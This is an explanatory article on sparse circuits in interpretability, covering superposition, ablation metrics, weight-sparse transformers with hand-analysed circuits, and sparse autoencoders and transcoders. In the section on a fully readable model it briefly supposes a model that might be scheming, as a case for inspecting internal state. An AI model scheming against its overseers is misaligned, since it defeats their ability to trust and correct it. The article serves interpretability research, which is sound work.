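# Sparse circuits and whether they make neural networks easier to understand and control

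## What a circuit is and why ordinary networks are hard to read

A neural network is a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does some job well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Training produces a working program but no description of how the program works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to supply that description by tracing how the network's internal parts turn an input into an output. A long-running idea in the field is that a given behaviour, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark or matching a verb to its subject, depends on only a small part of the network, which people can find, understand and perhaps change. Researchers call such a part a circuit, and they call a circuit sparse when it has few components and connections.

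Researchers disagree about how to find these circuits. Some train models in which most connections are missing. Others take ordinary models and translate their activity into learned "features", split their weights into simple pieces, or study their neurons directly. Still others think a full circuit explanation is the wrong goal.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls each token's running vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. The model then converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability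 that the token comes next.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information from one token's stream to another's, so a verb late in a sentence can depend on a subject near the start. An MLP layer works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function and outputs a single number, its activation. Further weights determine what that activation adds to the stream. The simplest nonlinear function in common use is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

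A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. The stream also has no natural axes. If it were rotated, and every weight matrix that touches it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so there is little reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something by itself. The nonlinear function, however, acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers a reason to look at neurons one at a time, though they may not find anything clear.

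### Nodes and edges

The circuit idea comes from work on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found that they could trace how it builds detectors out of simpler ones. A car detector, for instance, responds to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The researchers proposed that networks consist of such meaningful units, joined by weights into circuits that people can study rigorously.

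A circuit is a subset of a network's parts (nodes) and the connections through which one node affects another (edges) that is said to carry out one behaviour. Any subset of a network is a subgraph, so only the claim that it carries out a behaviour distinguishes a circuit from other subgraphs. Much of the dispute over circuits is about what would justify that claim.

Researchers choose what counts as a node. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used whole attention heads. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their explanation used 26 of the model's 144 heads, sorted into seven groups by what each does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used much smaller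 nodes, which are single neurons and single channels (one coordinate of a vector), and each edge is one nonzero weight. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two nodes, and they allow the circuit to differ from one input to the next. A node count therefore means little without knowing what the nodes are, since 26 heads contain far more weights than 26 neurons.

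### Superposition

Reading a circuit would be laborious even if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that the three share. Connections between polysemantic neurons are also hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which nobody can examine separately.

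The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their representations overlap. Olah and colleagues thought they had found an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so later layers can usually separate the two signals.

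Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show how this works. Each network receives a list of features x, where a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. It compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Multiplying the compressed vector h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction, and b is an adjustable offset.

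Take three features, A, B and C, and only two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so the best the network can do is to space them evenly, 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. Switching on A alone therefore gives a reading of 1 for A, as it should, and a false reading of −0.5 for each of the others. The ReLU then turns the negative readings into zero, and the recovery is perfect. With b set to zero, the possible cases come out like this:

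| Features on | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme works when one feature is on, but two features on together each register at half strength, and three do not register at all. Its usefulness depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, then about 99% of the inputs with any feature on have exactly one, and the network can represent a third feature with few errors. If each is on half the time, only 43% of those inputs have exactly one, and errors are frequent.

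As expected, the trained networks with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important features and dropped the rest when features were on most of the time. When features were rare, the networks stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each produces a false reading of about +0.31 in the other. A ReLU does not remove positive numbers, so the networks learned a slightly negative b to reduce this false reading. Elhage and colleagues show that without the nonlinear function, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

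If A points along the horizontal axis, the horizontal coordinate is 1 when A is on and −0.5 when either B or C is on. The vertical coordinate is 0 for A, 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. If these two coordinates were neurons, each would respond to more than one unrelated feature, and a researcher who studied them one at a time would call them polysemantic. This would happen because the three features, though arranged in an orderly way, don't all lie along the axes.

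Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Superposition is only one possible cause of the polysemantic units observed in networks, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. The simplest does not require more features than neurons. If two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the two neurons that carry them, both neurons will respond to both features. Researchers now dispute how far superposition explains real models. Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues (2026) cite ample evidence for it in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, while Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its classic examples.

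### What "sparse" means

Sparse means mostly zero, but researchers use the word for different things, which causes confusion. A short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, separates three uses. Activation sparsity means that each unit is active only occasionally, so only a few are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most of the network's connections are exactly zero. Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features.

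A network can have one kind of sparsity without another. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features, gives sparse activations by design. But each feature might still influence thousands of later ones, which would make the map of their connections hard to follow. Conversely, a neuron with only three incoming weights could be active on every word of every text. Weight sparsity does bring circuit sparsity, as the post points out, if we treat the neurons and residual channels themselves as the features. The models that Gao and colleagues trained have some weight sparsity and some activation sparsity. In the sparsest of them, about 1 in 1,000 weights and about 1 in 4 activations are nonzero.

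"Sparsity" can also describe the size of a single circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that many researchers report sparsity as the share of the whole network's edges that the circuit contains. Arora and colleagues use the word in a similar sense when they call circuits sparse in the neuron basis. They study ordinary dense models, in which almost all weights are nonzero, and find that a small number of neurons accounts for a particular behaviour.

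### Testing a circuit by ablation

To test whether a proposed circuit is responsible for a behavior, researchers switch off parts of the network and see what changes, a method called ablation. Zero ablation sets a unit's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some collection of texts. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6 and averages 5. Setting it to 0 gives later layers a value that never occurred in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Setting it to 5 removes what the neuron conveyed about this particular input and disturbs little else. Arora and colleagues cite the disruption from unfamiliar values as the drawback of zero ablation, although it is the simpler method.

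The average depends on which texts go into it. Gao and colleagues average over the model's general training data. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) averages over examples of the task under study, so an ablated node keeps information about the task in general and loses only what is specific to the sentence. A circuit that passes under the task average might fail under the broader one, which removes more information.

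Marks and colleagues turned such tests into two scores, which Arora and colleagues also use. Let m be some measure of performance, averaged over many examples. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, M∖C for everything outside the circuit, and ∅ for the case where every node is ablated. Then:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the performance that remains when researchers ablate everything except the circuit, and m(M∖C) is the performance that remains when they ablate only the circuit. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Confusingly, a low completeness score means that the circuit is complete, because the rest of the network cannot do the task without it.

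For example, after the phrase "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". Suppose the full model scores 4.0, or odds of about 55 to 1 for the right verb. With everything ablated, the score is 0.5, a slight preference for "have" that doesn't depend on the sentence. The circuit alone scores 3.3, and the model with the circuit removed scores 1.2. The difference to explain is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.8, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2. So the circuit alone recovers four fifths of the effect, and the rest of the network can still produce one fifth without it.

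The scores in this example add up to 1, but they don't have to. A network may have two separate routes to the same answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one of them would then have both a faithfulness and a completeness near 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports milder cases of this in a small model trained on children's stories. Of 16 circuits with 20 neurons each, 14 reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95. The paper measures completeness differently, as the fraction of the right word's probability that remains when the circuit is removed, and only 11 circuits scored 0.2 or lower. For some prompts, then, the circuit reproduced the prediction, but removing it left much of the probability intact. Faithfulness can also exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit, on balance, suppressed the answer. A score of 1.1 therefore overshoots the full network's result and is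 no better than 0.9.

Both criteria come from Wang and colleagues, along with a third, minimality, which requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. Their completeness test required the circuit and the full model to still agree after removing any group of the circuit's nodes from both. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such groups, so nobody tests them all, and later researchers have mostly used a less strict test that removes the whole circuit from the model once.

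All of these scores also depend on how the ablation was done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices involved in an ablation, and *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that zero and mean ablation identify notably different nodes for the same task.

### Readable, real and useful for control

People who present a circuit often say that it is readable and that it is what the model really computes, and they say or hint that knowing it gives control over the model's behaviour. A circuit is readable if a person can follow what each node does and why the edges join them. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, and Marks and colleagues tested them separately. They had crowdworkers rate how interpretable the features were, measured faithfulness and completeness by ablation, and tested control by removing from a classifier the features that a person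 judged irrelevant and checking whether it then relied on the right information.

A circuit can pass the ablation tests and still be impossible to read. The entire network, for example, has a faithfulness of exactly 1 and a completeness of exactly 0, but keeping every node explains nothing. The opposite failure, a readable circuit that misrepresents the model, is harder to notice because a clear explanation is persuasive. Gao and colleagues warn that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions and not only the model's own mechanisms. A circuit can also be readable because it leaves things out. Marks and colleagues wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand, so they raised the threshold for including a node until 86 were left. Their account of how the model handles agreement across a relative clause is clear and plausible, but the circuit's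 faithfulness was 0.21, which means that by their own measure it covers about a fifth of what the model does.

Controlling a network is a step beyond understanding it. Olah and colleagues held that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, which is a fair test of understanding. But a correct prediction about one behaviour doesn't show what else the edit does, because the same nodes may serve behaviours that nobody was studying. Removing a circuit also may not stop the behaviour. In the worked case above, the model without its circuit still scores 1.2, so it still gives the right verb about three times the probability of the wrong one.

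## The case for training models with mostly zero weights

Most circuit research starts from a finished dense model and tries to untangle it. To prevent the tangle, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train a language model in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then look for circuits in that model. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes that a network with many more neurons than usual, each with only a few dozen connections, may be simpler and easier to understand.

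The three-feature example above gives a reason to expect this. In two dimensions, the features needed five nonzero weights: one for A, which lies along an axis, and two each for B and C. With a third dimension, the network could give every feature its own axis and would need only three. An ordinary network has a fixed width and no penalty for extra nonzero weights, so it benefits from superposition. Gao and colleagues instead fix the number of nonzero weights and make the model wide. Spreading a concept over many channels then uses up connections that the model needs for something else.

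### Training a sparse model

The architecture is close to that of GPT-2. Most of the experiments use eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 channels and inputs of up to 256 tokens. The training data is Python code that the team generated with two versions of GPT-4. It consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens closer to ordinary Python. The team hoped that the simple code would make interesting circuits appear in smaller models, but did not test this.

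The main change to training comes after each step of the optimiser, which adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the prediction error. The researchers then keep only the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if the weights are 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.05 and only two can be kept, the last two become zero. They can become nonzero again because the optimiser keeps computing updates for them. If a later update changes the third weight from 0 to −0.8 and leaves the others alone, the third weight is kept and the −0.7 is set to zero.

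The model starts fully dense, and the permitted share of nonzero weights usually shrinks gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The researchers also keep at least four nonzero values in each neuron, because a neuron that loses its connections tends to go permanently dead.

The training method restricts activations less strictly than weights. Wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes something or writes back, the model keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values. Some activation sparsity improved the balance between capability and circuit size, but too much worsened it.

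One part of the model stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary, or about 4.2 million entries. The table raises or lowers the score of each possible next token according to the current token. Without it, the sparse weights would have to memorise which tokens commonly follow which. The team accepts this exception because each entry has an obvious meaning.

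### Finding the circuit for a task

The sparse models in the main scaling experiments still have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million nonzero weights, far too many to read one by one. The researchers therefore wrote 20 small Python tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the part of the model that handles each task. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must decide whether to follow a variable with `.add`, for a set, or `+=`, for a string. The examples come in pairs with opposite answers, and in these two tasks the paired examples differ only in the opening quotation mark or in how the code first defines the variable.

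The team counts each read and each write as a separate node, so even a single neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to one residual channel counts as three nodes and two edges.

Nobody could test every subset of so many nodes, so the researchers train the selection itself, which they call a mask. Each node i gets an adjustable number τᵢ between −1 and 1. The node stays in the circuit if τᵢ is positive. Otherwise the search mean-ablates it, for every prompt and at every token. The model's own weights do not change. The search then adjusts the τ values to minimise

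task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept)

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits.

On/off switches are awkward to train because gradient-based training depends on how the loss changes when τᵢ changes slightly. A slight change almost never flips a switch, so it almost never affects the loss. Gao and colleagues get round this by computing the loss with the real switch and the updates with a smooth S-shaped curve in its place. The updates are only approximately right, but the method finds much smaller circuits than the simpler approach of keeping the nodes with the largest estimated effect on the task.

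The researchers repeat the search hundreds of times with different settings for each model and task, then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15. That corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%, since e^−0.15 is 0.86. Guessing between the two tokens would give a loss of 0.69.

Pruned models are often badly calibrated, so the researchers also rescale and shift each circuit's output scores, though they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Because the adjustment is the same for every input, it cannot create a distinction that the circuit fails to make, but it can turn a slight preference for the right answer into a strong one. The circuit alone may therefore carry a weaker signal than its final loss suggests.

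### Smaller circuits

To compare sparse and dense models fairly, the team chose one of each with the same pretraining loss, so the two predict Python code equally well overall. At any given level of task performance, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. This figure uses a geometric mean across tasks so that a few very large circuits don't dominate it. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 edges, the geometric mean is 100, while the arithmetic mean is 505.

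Some of the gap may come from how the researchers count edges. Their search removes nodes, not edges, so every nonzero weight between two surviving nodes counts. If 20 channels and the 20 neurons that take input from them survive in a dense model, that adds 400 edges, even if most hardly matter. In a sparse model, most of those 400 weights are zero. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be better, and this might narrow the gap. Still, the sparse model performs as well without those connections, whereas someone studying the dense circuit would first have to find out which of the 400 to ignore.

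Sparse circuits can still be large in absolute terms. For the models in the scaling experiments, the average circuit has roughly 500 to 4,000 edges. The diagrams that made the work well known show much simpler circuits.

The team also tested whether the circuits are sufficient for the task (faithfulness) and necessary for it (completeness). The circuits maintain task performance on their own, and ablating only their few nodes severely damages it. These tests do not show whether a circuit reflects the model's normal computation. Drori, who replicated the main results, argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that it may not.

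### Capability against readability

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. When the researchers kept the number of nonzero weights fixed and made the model wider, its circuits shrank and its predictions improved. The wider model can do anything the narrower one can, since it could leave the extra neurons unconnected, and it has fewer nonzero weights per neuron. This matters more to the case for sparse training than the 16-fold difference, because it suggests a way to get models that are both more capable and easier to understand.

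The improvement has only been shown over a limited range. When Gao and colleagues presented their work in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, their abstract still warned, as the original had, that keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights "remains a challenge". Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Training on more data improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

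Circuit size is also only a stand-in for readability, and another measure gave partly different results. A node is easier to explain if it is either on or off, because nobody has to explain why its activation was 3.1 and not 2.4. The researchers therefore replaced each node's activation with one of two fixed values and measured how much performance on the task fell. As they had hoped, wider models generally lost less performance. But at a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights also lost less, although their circuits were larger. The results were noisy, but they leave open the possibility that the sparsest model's nodes are not the easiest to explain, even though its circuits are the smallest.

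### Closing a string

The researchers analyzed three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. They removed leftover nodes that had little effect, described what each remaining node does, and checked the descriptions by changing activations and observing the output.

The quotation mark task gave the cleanest result. The model that produced it has 118 million weights, including zeros, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, which accompanies the released code.

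An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's residual stream. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each token so far to get a score, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values, weighted by those shares. A token's key therefore affects how much weight the token gets, and its value determines what it contributes. Queries, keys and values are normally vectors, but this circuit uses only one number from each.

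The model treats an opening parenthesis and the quotation mark after it as one token. The circuit then works as follows:

1. The vector for the opening token marks a double quote in one residual channel and a single quote in another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these channels. The result is a "quote detector" in channel 985, which is positive for either kind of quote, and a "quote type classifier" in channel 460, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
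3. Several layers later, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the last token is always about the same positive number, so the head gives most of the weight to the opening quote and little to the text in between.
4. The head writes the quote type into channel 83 at the last token. A positive value there favours closing with a double quote, and a negative value favours a single one.

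An example with invented numbers shows why the intervening text barely affects the head's output. If the query is 4, and the key is 2 at the opening quote and 0 at 50 other tokens, the scores are 8 for the quote and 0 for each of the others. Each token's share of attention is proportional to e raised to its score, which is about 2,981 for the quote and 1 for each other token, so the quote receives 2,981/3,031, or 98%. If the quote's value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, and all other values are 0, the head outputs +0.98 for a double quote and −0.98 for a single quote.

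The researchers' diagram shows the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. To check their simplification of the query, they replaced it with a constant throughout the general training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting the query to zero raised it by 0.000147, so a constant accounts for most of what the query does but not quite all of it.

Some nodes keep the same meaning outside the task. Across the general training data, channel 83 is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. The team acknowledges that it picked this example and that other nodes are less clear.

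### Counting brackets

Another task is to close a Python list, with `]` if it is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The circuit for this task comes from a larger model, with 475 million weights including the zeros. The weights are public, in OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so other researchers can check the account.

The circuit begins with the token `[`, whose vector activates three residual channels. A head in layer 2 adds these channels to form its value, which is active at each open bracket. The head's query is almost zero, so every token gets about the same score and the head averages the values over the text so far. It writes this average to channel 1249, where a larger number means deeper nesting.

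A head in layer 4 then turns this graded number into a decision using an attention sink, an extra entry that takes a share of the attention but contributes nothing to the output. The nesting signal is the head's query. When it is small, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When it is large enough, attention shifts to the real tokens and the head writes a positive number to channel 1079, which makes `]]` more likely.

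For a rough illustration, treat the earlier text as a single token whose score is 70 times the nesting signal, and give the sink a score of 10.5. A signal of 0.1 then gets 3% of the attention and a signal of 0.2 gets 97%, with the switch at 0.15. A model that worked this way would make systematic mistakes:

| Input | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, correct |
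| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]`, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then found them in the unpruned model. When a comment with a stray open bracket came before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When a nested list was lengthened, up to about 70 elements, the activation of channel 1249 fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, and a single bracket eventually became the model's more likely output. The researchers call this context dilution.

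Correctly predicting both attacks is better evidence than a good ablation score, because the task examples that produced the circuit did not include these attacks and an incorrect account of the mechanism would have been unlikely to predict both. In the long-list test, the error also came with the expected fall in the channel that carries the nesting signal, which supports the proposed cause.

In a later version of the paper, the team reports that the attack also works on dense models of similar capability, as would be expected if they too count brackets by averaging. This evidence is weaker than the result in the sparse model, because a dense model could fail on long lists for some other reason, such as having seen few of them in training. But it does show that the weakness is not limited to sparsely trained models, and that studying a sparse model can suggest where to look for errors in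 a dense one.

The simple account of the circuit also depends on a manual simplification. Layer 3 writes to channel 1249 too, but it mostly amplifies what layer 2 already wrote there, so the researchers removed layer 3 and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. To justify this, they replaced layer 3's contribution to that channel with a multiple of layer 2's and measured the loss on general data. The loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so most of the contribution was redundant. They warn that using this method freely could hide superposition.

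### Tracking the type of a variable

The third circuit is less complete. The code defines a variable named `current` as either a set or an empty string, and many tokens later the model must choose between `.add` and `+=`. A head in layer 4 first copies the name `current` onto the token that shows the type, such as `set()`. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as a query to find that token, whose key now contains the same name, and copies the type from it.

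The researchers express less confidence as the tasks get harder. They are "confident" about how the model closes strings and "reasonably confident" about the brackets. Their account of variable types is what they believe after inspecting a circuit they could only partly interpret.

### Connections outside the task

The researchers found all three circuits through a search guided by examples of a known task. They would eventually like to work without such examples, by labelling nodes and following their edges to find out what the model does. That would let them discover behaviours nobody had thought to test. Whether this is practical depends partly on how many connections the nodes have to the rest of the network, so the researchers counted those connections.

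| Circuit | Parts counted | Edges to the rest of the network | The team's view of tracing it without task data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Optimistic |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the simple account | Probably difficult |
| Variable type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Possibly difficult |

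The 1,217 edges belong to 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that the bracket account omits. Someone who started from the model rather than the task would have to work through those too. A person could check the string circuit's 41 edges in an afternoon, but checking the bracket circuit's roughly 1,500 would be a much larger job.

The parts outside these circuits are also harder to understand. The paper described randomly chosen nodes as somewhat interpretable. Leo Gao, who led the project, later wrote in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits. More encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

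### The aim of a fully readable model

Supporters of sparse training argue that its circuits explain behaviour in fine detail. Wang and colleagues explained a behaviour of GPT-2 small using 26 attention heads, which have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and their explanation leaves out the MLP layers. Gao judges that half a dozen channels and neurons in a sparse model now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because the OpenAI team trained a new model to be readable while Wang and colleagues studied an existing one.

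The circuits also apply to every example of a task. Gao and colleagues call them "global rather than datapoint dependent" because the same nodes have to work for all prompts and at all positions. Methods for dense models often produce a separate map for each prompt, and that map may not explain how the model handles other prompts.

The researchers do not expect to train the most capable models this way, because of the cost. Their main aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. They think that completely understanding even one such model could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition. Gao's nearer goal is an interpretable GPT-1, and Gao expects that studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger, which shows a program's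 internal state directly, and behavioural tests to adding print statements and guessing from the output. Seeing the internal state would matter most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for instance when a model might be scheming.

A readable model would help researchers understand other models only if the same mechanisms recur in them. Gao and colleagues find it plausible that sparse and dense transformers of different sizes learn the same basic circuit patterns, and they have begun training mappings between activations to link sparse models to dense ones. As preliminary evidence, they compared which tokens are hard for each kind of model to predict. Sparse and dense models agreed about as closely as two dense models trained from different random starting points. But some tokens are hard for any model to predict because the preceding text does not determine them, so models could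 agree this closely and still compute their predictions differently.

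## The case for translating activations into learned features

Other researchers study the dense model directly, so they don't need to know whether sparse and dense models share mechanisms. They train a second network to translate the dense model's activations into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then look for circuits among those features. The original model does not change, so it loses no capability, and the method works on models that people already use.

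### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes a vector of activations x, such as one token's residual stream, and breaks it down as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each vᵢ is the direction of one feature and has length 1. The number fᵢ is that feature's activation on this input, b is a fixed offset, and ε is whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. In the usual design, the SAE computes each activation with a learned vector eᵢ and a learned number cᵢ:

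fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Training then minimises

‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, makes active features costly, and λ sets how costly.

The earlier example of three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane shows why the penalty matters. Their directions add up to zero, so the vector for A alone equals both 1 × A and 1.5 × A + 0.5 × B + 0.5 × C. The penalty is λ for the first description and 2.5λ for the second, so training favours the one with a single active feature. But the penalty also makes that feature's activation too small. With only A on, at activation f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, A gets an activation of 0.9 when its true strength is 1.

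This loss does not measure whether the features make sense to people, so researchers have to check that separately. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with 64 features for each dimension of the activations. Crowdworkers rated the features significantly more interpretable than neurons. The SAEs failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

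### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues then looked for circuits whose nodes are features and the errors ε. They scored each node by its effect on the output. For example, with the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", the output can be measured by m, the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". A node's score is the change in m when the model runs on "The teacher" but the node is set to its value on "The teachers".

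Measuring this directly would take a separate run of the model for every node. A cheaper estimate is

effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the node) × (new value − old value)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes. Suppose a feature for singular nouns has an activation of 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and that m falls by 0.4 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is −0.4 × (0 − 3) = 1.2, which multiplies the odds of "are" against "is" by about 3.3.

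The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the feature. If m hardly responds to the feature near 3 but responds strongly near 0, the slope at 3 is almost zero and an important feature looks irrelevant. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was too low in the earliest layers, so they used the slopes at ten points between the old and new values. They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold and scored the edges in a similar way.

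The main test was subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence. The verb directly followed its subject ("The parents"), sat inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), or came after a relative clause or a prepositional phrase. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the performance, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

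This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage. Marks and colleagues point out that an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. They also counted single coordinates of the residual stream as "neurons", though there was little reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues later tested neurons inside the MLP layers and found them to be as sparse a basis as SAE features.

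However, the features did make an unfamiliar mechanism readable. In phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect that "athlete" is singular and generally promote singular verbs. Others detect the boundary of the relative clause and help carry this information to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the main verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases overlaps heavily with this one, so Pythia-70M handles both structures in much the same way.

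Researchers also do not have to choose the behaviour in advance. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped pieces of text by how the model processes them and found circuits for thousands of groups. In one group, the model continues a numbered sequence. The circuit for this group combined features for counting upwards with features that recognise a repeated pattern and copy the earlier number, although the group had looked like a single behaviour.

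### Why transcoders suit circuits better

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but not the computation between two points. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The slope of the later feature with respect to the earlier one summarises the effect for one input, but it may be quite different for another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, argue that circuits through such layers either become unmanageably large or fail to separate what happens on one input from what happens in general.

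A transcoder replaces the layer's computation. It reads the same vector x that the MLP layer reads, and it tries to reproduce what the layer writes:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

MLP(x) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Here zᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is the vector it adds to the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues train the transcoder to match the layer's output, again with an L1 penalty on the activations. The transcoder is in effect a much wider MLP layer in which few neurons are active at once.

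Researchers can now read the direct link between two features from the weights. Feature i writes along dᵢ, and a later feature j reads along eⱼ, so the strength of the link is dᵢ · eⱼ. If that number is 0.5 and feature i has an activation of 2, it adds 1 to the input of feature j. On another prompt the activation may differ, but the 0.5 does not. (This leaves out attention and the rescaling that transformers apply before each layer, both of which depend on the input.)

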